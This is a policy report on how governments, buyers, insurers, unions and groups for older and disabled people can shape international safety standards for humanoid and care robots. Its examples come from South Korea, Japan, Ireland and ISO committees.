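The convenor of ISO's group on service robot safety also chairs a British subcommittee on robot ethics, according to a biography from the Royal Academy of Engineering. Britain makes few robots, but someone who knows British ethical concerns well sets the agenda for a standard on robots in homes and shops. Convenors are supposed to be neutral, so this one can't simply insert British wording. The post also takes a lot of time, which an employer or government usually has to pay for.

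Singapore's enterprise agency and ASTM worked outside the formal committees, using an industry workshop to help prepare their white paper on embodied AI. The paper is not binding, but a committee short of time may borrow from it. This chance to influence a standard ends, like the convenor's, once the experts have finished the text.

### Injury data

The pressure limits in ISO 10218 come largely from one study. Germany's statutory accident insurers paid researchers at the University of Mainz to press a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body until the pressure became painful. The speeds of robot arms around the world now depend partly on those pain thresholds.

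None of the volunteers was a child or a frail older person. If a study of people over 80 showed that the force limit for the chest should be 140 newtons instead of 280, the permitted speed in the spring calculation for a 20-kilogram robot part would fall from about 0.49 to 0.24 metres per second. Pain is also the wrong measure for some people, because a push that barely hurts a 30-year-old could knock over an 85-year-old and break their hip.

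A country that wants different limits has an opportunity now. NSAI's work programme includes ISO 15066-1, a new project on biomechanical thresholds that had only just begun when the report came out. Even a country without a robot industry could measure older volunteers, which takes a university hospital, an ethics committee and probably several years. Researchers couldn't ethically do the same with toddlers, so they would have to estimate limits from accident records, crash-test dummies and simulations. If the results arrive after the committee has set its limits, they will have to wait for the next revision.

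### South Korea's programme

South Korea has budgeted large sums for "physical AI", roughly the same thing as embodied AI. In August 2026 the budget minister announced 6.7 trillion won for physical AI and humanoids, with 600 billion for the humanoid industry in 2027 alone (이데일리, *박홍근 “피지컬 AI·휴머노이드 생태계에 6.7조 투입…골든타임 잡겠다*, 2026). Total government spending on physical AI is due to rise from about 900 billion won to 3.1 trillion in 2027, a little over $2 billion (김, *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*, 2026). These amounts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

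South Korea's standards programme started later. In July, *피지컬 AI 표준 경쟁 본격화…중국은 로드맵, 한국은 기반 마련* (김, 2026) reported that the country had an international working group and research plans but no roadmap like China's. A forum of about 20 companies began work in August. Its members write a standard, which an industry association can adopt before it becomes a national standard and then an international proposal. *피지컬 AI 국제표준 선점 나선다…KOSA·TTA, 산업계 협력 강화* (한, 2026) reports that the forum's subjects include robot data and whether a model trained in simulation behaves reliably in the real world.

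South Korea has experience in international standards committees. In an interview in *K-표준이 곧 시장 제패 무기* (안, 2026), the new head of its standards agency called standards a weapon for dominating markets. The country has made 1,514 international proposals, holds 297 posts in ISO and the IEC, and beat India and Austria to keep its seat on ISO's council for 2027 to 2029. The agency wants about 140 national and international standards by 2030, but these cover cars, drones and other fields as well as robots. China is aiming for at least 100 for humanoids alone by 2028.

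On September 11 the agency published KS B 7331, a standard for actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot. LG, HD Hyundai Robotics, Doosan Robotics and Yujin Robot plan to use it, according to *LG Electronics, Korean robot-makers team up to standardize actuators* (Moon, 2026). The standard gives suppliers a common way to describe a joint's performance and connections, but does not make all joints interchangeable. LG wants to sell actuators worldwide from 2027, so it would benefit if foreign buyers adopted the same descriptions.

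### Buying robots before the standard exists

The South Korean government plans to buy about 1,700 robots in 2027, including 250 domestic humanoids that will go mostly to universities and research institutes. By 2030 it plans to have bought 5,000 robots in total, including 1,080 domestic humanoids. 김명희 (2026) reports in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* that the national robot institute has started drafting a safety and performance guideline because no international standard is ready. The industry expects one around 2029 at the earliest, somewhat later than the ISO group's schedule, and South Korea's certification centre for humanoids won't be finished until 2030.

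The guideline could therefore determine what Korean manufacturers build for several years. Companies outside China made only about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so an order for 250 equals about a tenth of their annual output at that rate. The drafters have to consider falls, dropped objects and mistakes by the AI model, as well as the robot's weight and speed. If they measure falls well, South Korea will have a tested method to offer ISO.

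Domestic manufacturers will strongly influence that method. *LG전자, 한국로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 경쟁력 강화* (황, 2026) reports that LG will help the institute build its evaluation system and will submit its own CLOiD robot for trial certification. LG's knowledge of how its robot fails should improve the tests, but the company also has an interest in tests that CLOiD can pass.

Existing workplace rules require fences around industrial robots, which would prevent humanoids from walking around among workers. In October, South Korea relaxed the rules for 20 humanoids in chip, car and other factories, according to 星島日報's *南韓放寬安全規例，批准首批20台人形機械人進入工廠測試* (2026). If each works eight hours a day for 250 days a year, together they will log 40,000 hours annually. That is enough to measure stopping distances and record near misses, but the 20 robots would take 75 years to reach the three million failure-free hours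 needed to show that dangerous failures are very rare. The 1,080 humanoids planned for 2030 could reach that total in about 17 months.

According to Chen (2026), in *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI*, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the Chinese manufacturers trying to sell robots in South Korea, where they have to obtain certification and find local partners. Certification gives South Korea some influence over the design of Chinese robots, as long as manufacturers think its market is worth the effort of complying.

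The Korean government could waste this influence if its ministries don't agree on requirements, because foreign companies can't easily design for them until they do. 이 (2026), in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*, reports that bills from different ministries take different approaches to safety and liability. There is also a dispute over how much of the robot must be Korean in a separate 53.5 billion won contest to choose a "national team" humanoid, according to 이데일리's *'국가대표 휴머노이드' 선발에 535억…국산화 기준 쟁점* (2026).

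### Japan and care robots

Japan showed more than a decade ago that a government can bring its own criteria into ISO. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013) reported that ISO would base its safety standards for care robots on Japanese government criteria. They covered robots that help people walk or use the toilet, lift patients, and monitor people with dementia. ISO 13482 followed in 2014, and Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, was among the first certified products.

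The published standard was broader than Japan's list. It divided personal care robots into mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. Robots that help with walking and lifting fit well under physical assistants, but robots that monitor people with dementia have no type of their own. Japan therefore seems to have had more influence over how to assess the robots than over which problems the standard addressed.

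Japan's current spending is also large, though less specific to humanoids. Its industry ministry budgeted about 387 billion yen in fiscal 2026 for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. Its most visible role in embodied AI standards is in the ITU focus group, where Japanese editors work on accessibility and the roadmap. Japan's experience with care robots would be particularly useful for accessibility, because many people who use those robots can't walk, speak or see well.

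### What a buyer can put in a contract

A hospital can set safety conditions in its contract with a manufacturer without waiting for ISO. It can require the manufacturer to measure the robot's stopping distance with a full load, repeat the fall test after every update that affects movement, and report serious accidents at other customers' sites. These conditions bind the manufacturer as soon as both sides sign. The hospital has to pay someone to write and check them, and it will probably get fewer bids and higher prices.

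German carmakers have used their buying power to promote a common interface for mobile robots. Their association, the VDA, worked with machinery makers on VDA 5050, which was first published in 2019 and lets one control system direct vehicles from several suppliers. Carmakers could then require suppliers to support it when bidding for orders. The same companies could agree on a fall test for humanoids, perhaps faster than ISO could.

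Private contracts for humanoids are rarely published, so it is hard to know how many already include such conditions. A hotel that wants one robot probably has to accept the manufacturer's terms. Hospitals often buy through purchasing groups, which can negotiate for all their members. But buyers don't always share the interests of the people near the robot. The owner of a shopping mall may want a humanoid to dance close to the audience because a distant robot attracts fewer people.

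### Insurers

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Many cars that had done well in other tests did badly in this one, and manufacturers strengthened later models even though no law required them to pass. Insurers could similarly fund a public fall test for humanoids.

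Insurers can also reward safer robots with lower premiums. Suppose one robot in 500 injures someone each year and the average claim is $200,000. The expected cost is $400 per robot per year. If a model that passes the fall test causes half as many injuries, the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $200. With the full reduction, a buyer would recover the cost of $500 in padding in two and a half years.

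Insurers don't yet have enough data because there are few humanoids and even fewer claims. A new AI model could also make last year's claims a poor guide. An insurer can still exclude public performances from cover or require a barrier while it gathers more data. That would quickly affect mall shows, but only where the organiser must have insurance or wants it.

### Ireland's one comment

Ireland shows how much standards work a small country can follow. In 2025 its robotics committee voted in 17 of 28 international ballots. The industrial safety group held four meetings that year, and Ireland sent one person to two of them. If all 15 of the ISO committee's numbered working groups met that often, attending every meeting would take 60 trips a year. At €3,000 a trip, that would cost €180,000 before salaries.

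The Irish committee lists four working groups that it follows, but not the one on dynamically stable robots, although ISO 25785-1 is on the committee's programme for 2026. Ireland writes no robot standards of its own and adopts ISO texts after they have become European standards, so its main chance to change them comes while ISO is still working on them.

During the revision of ISO 10218-1, experts spent three meetings arguing over whether to require one particular design for safety functions, in which a single fault can't disable the protection. In January 2021, an Irish comment gave them a way to allow other designs. Ireland had the right expertise because the Irish committee's chairman at the time, Tom Meany, was a functional safety specialist at the chip company Analog Devices. A small country with a specialist in the subject can influence one clause, but it can't cover a whole standards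 programme this way.

### Countries with no robot industry

ISO has more than 170 members, but only 43 take part in or observe its robotics committee. The other three-quarters or so, mostly from developing countries, are absent from day-to-day work on robots. Many can still vote on a draft international standard, and larger countries may ask for their support. In 2020, Burundi spoke for ten African countries in favour of China's New IP proposal. A group like that could also bargain, for example by asking for a test that laboratories can perform without expensive equipment.

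Importing countries can more easily regulate how people use a robot than how companies build it. Suppose the hotels on an island want 50 humanoids at $20,000 each. If the government required a special test that cost $100,000, the manufacturer would spend a tenth of its sales there on the test, and might decide not to sell there. But the government could require venues to put barriers around robot performances and report injuries, which would cost the manufacturer nothing. Hotel inspectors could check the barriers without understanding neural networks.

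For the machine itself, the island would do better to accept the same test reports as a larger neighbour. Doing so would save money, but the island would also be adopting the neighbour's assumptions. If the tests covered only dry indoor floors, the island would need its own rule for robots beside a swimming pool.

### Workers, older people and disabled users

The Irish committee had 27 member organisations in 2025, including eight universities, several robot and automation suppliers, and the workplace safety regulator. None was a trade union, older people's organisation or disability group. Under EU law, the European consumer association ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation can take part in European standards work with public funding, but neither can vote on the final text.

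Workers can sometimes have more influence at their own workplace. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union said that no humanoid could enter the company's South Korean plants without a union agreement. Its main concern was jobs, but an agreement could also cover safe distances and the right to stop a robot. In Germany, works councils must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, which would include most humanoids with cameras. These powers don't help shoppers, or workers at companies without a union or works council.

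Older people are among the main intended users of home robots. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the groups working on ISO 13482 don't systematically represent older people. Lee argues more broadly that safety depends on how a person and a robot respond to each other. For example, an older woman might step back when a robot approaches, lose her balance and fall without the robot touching her, so the robot would still have complied with a contact limit.

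Lee says the revision discusses hazards like unpredictable behaviour but has no binding tests for them. A committee also has to decide what counts as normal. Lee asks, "Whose gait sets the baseline?" Once companies have sold robots based on one answer, changing it becomes much harder. A few older committee members can't represent everyone over 70, and a laboratory can't reproduce a home, but a committee could still test robots with a varied panel of older volunteers, and older members would be more likely to ask for one.

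Two IEEE projects address some of the same issues. One, which the IEEE Standards Association approved on June 4, 2026, is about safety and trust in relationships between people and robots, including inappropriate attachment. The approval came only 16 days after the interview with Lee, so the project was probably already in preparation. The other, P3707, sets technical requirements for embodied AI in elderly care. A care home or charity can influence IEEE projects more easily than ISO projects because IEEE's membership is open.

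A disability specialist has already helped change an American robot standard, UL 3300, which was published in 2024 and covers service robots in places such as restaurants and banks. An early draft put the needs of "vulnerable persons", including older adults, young children and disabled people, in an annex. The technical committee, which included the accessibility researcher J. Bern Jordan, moved them into the main text, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Making Robots Safer for Everyone, Including People with Disabilities* (2025). Engineers designing a robot's speaker or warning light now find these needs in the clauses they already read.

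Even after the change, advice on wheelchairs and walking canes, which may be missing from the training data of a robot's vision system, is only guidance. Consumers can apply to join the committee but must take part actively to keep their seats, which is much easier for a university researcher than for someone caring for a disabled relative.

### How late each method still works

The table starts with the methods that can be used latest. These tend to affect fewer robots at a time. For example, a contract may cover one hospital, while a number in an ISO standard can affect every manufacturer.

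| Method | Last useful moment | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace agreements | While the robot is in use | Still works |
| National rules on use | At any time | Still works |
| Contracts and insurance | Each purchase or renewal | Still works |
| European assessment | Before the Commission cites the standard | Works until then |
| Coalition of national bodies | Final vote | Expires |
| Convening and editing | When the experts finish the text | Expires |
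| Technical comments, including from users | Vote on the draft international standard | Expires |
| Injury and test data | Before the committee settles its limits | Waits for a revision |

ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in mid-2026, so national bodies should have another chance to propose changes when it becomes a draft international standard. In Britain, for example, the trade association MTA collects comments on new robot proposals and passes them to the national committee. A care home or union could also ask its national body to propose changes, if it hears about the draft in time.

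It is probably too late to add tests for older people to the new ISO 13482, which is already a final draft. Rejecting the draft would leave the 2014 edition in place. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a review doesn't have to lead to a new edition. The current revision has taken until 2026, and if the next one also comes 12 years later, the tests won't be added until 2038.
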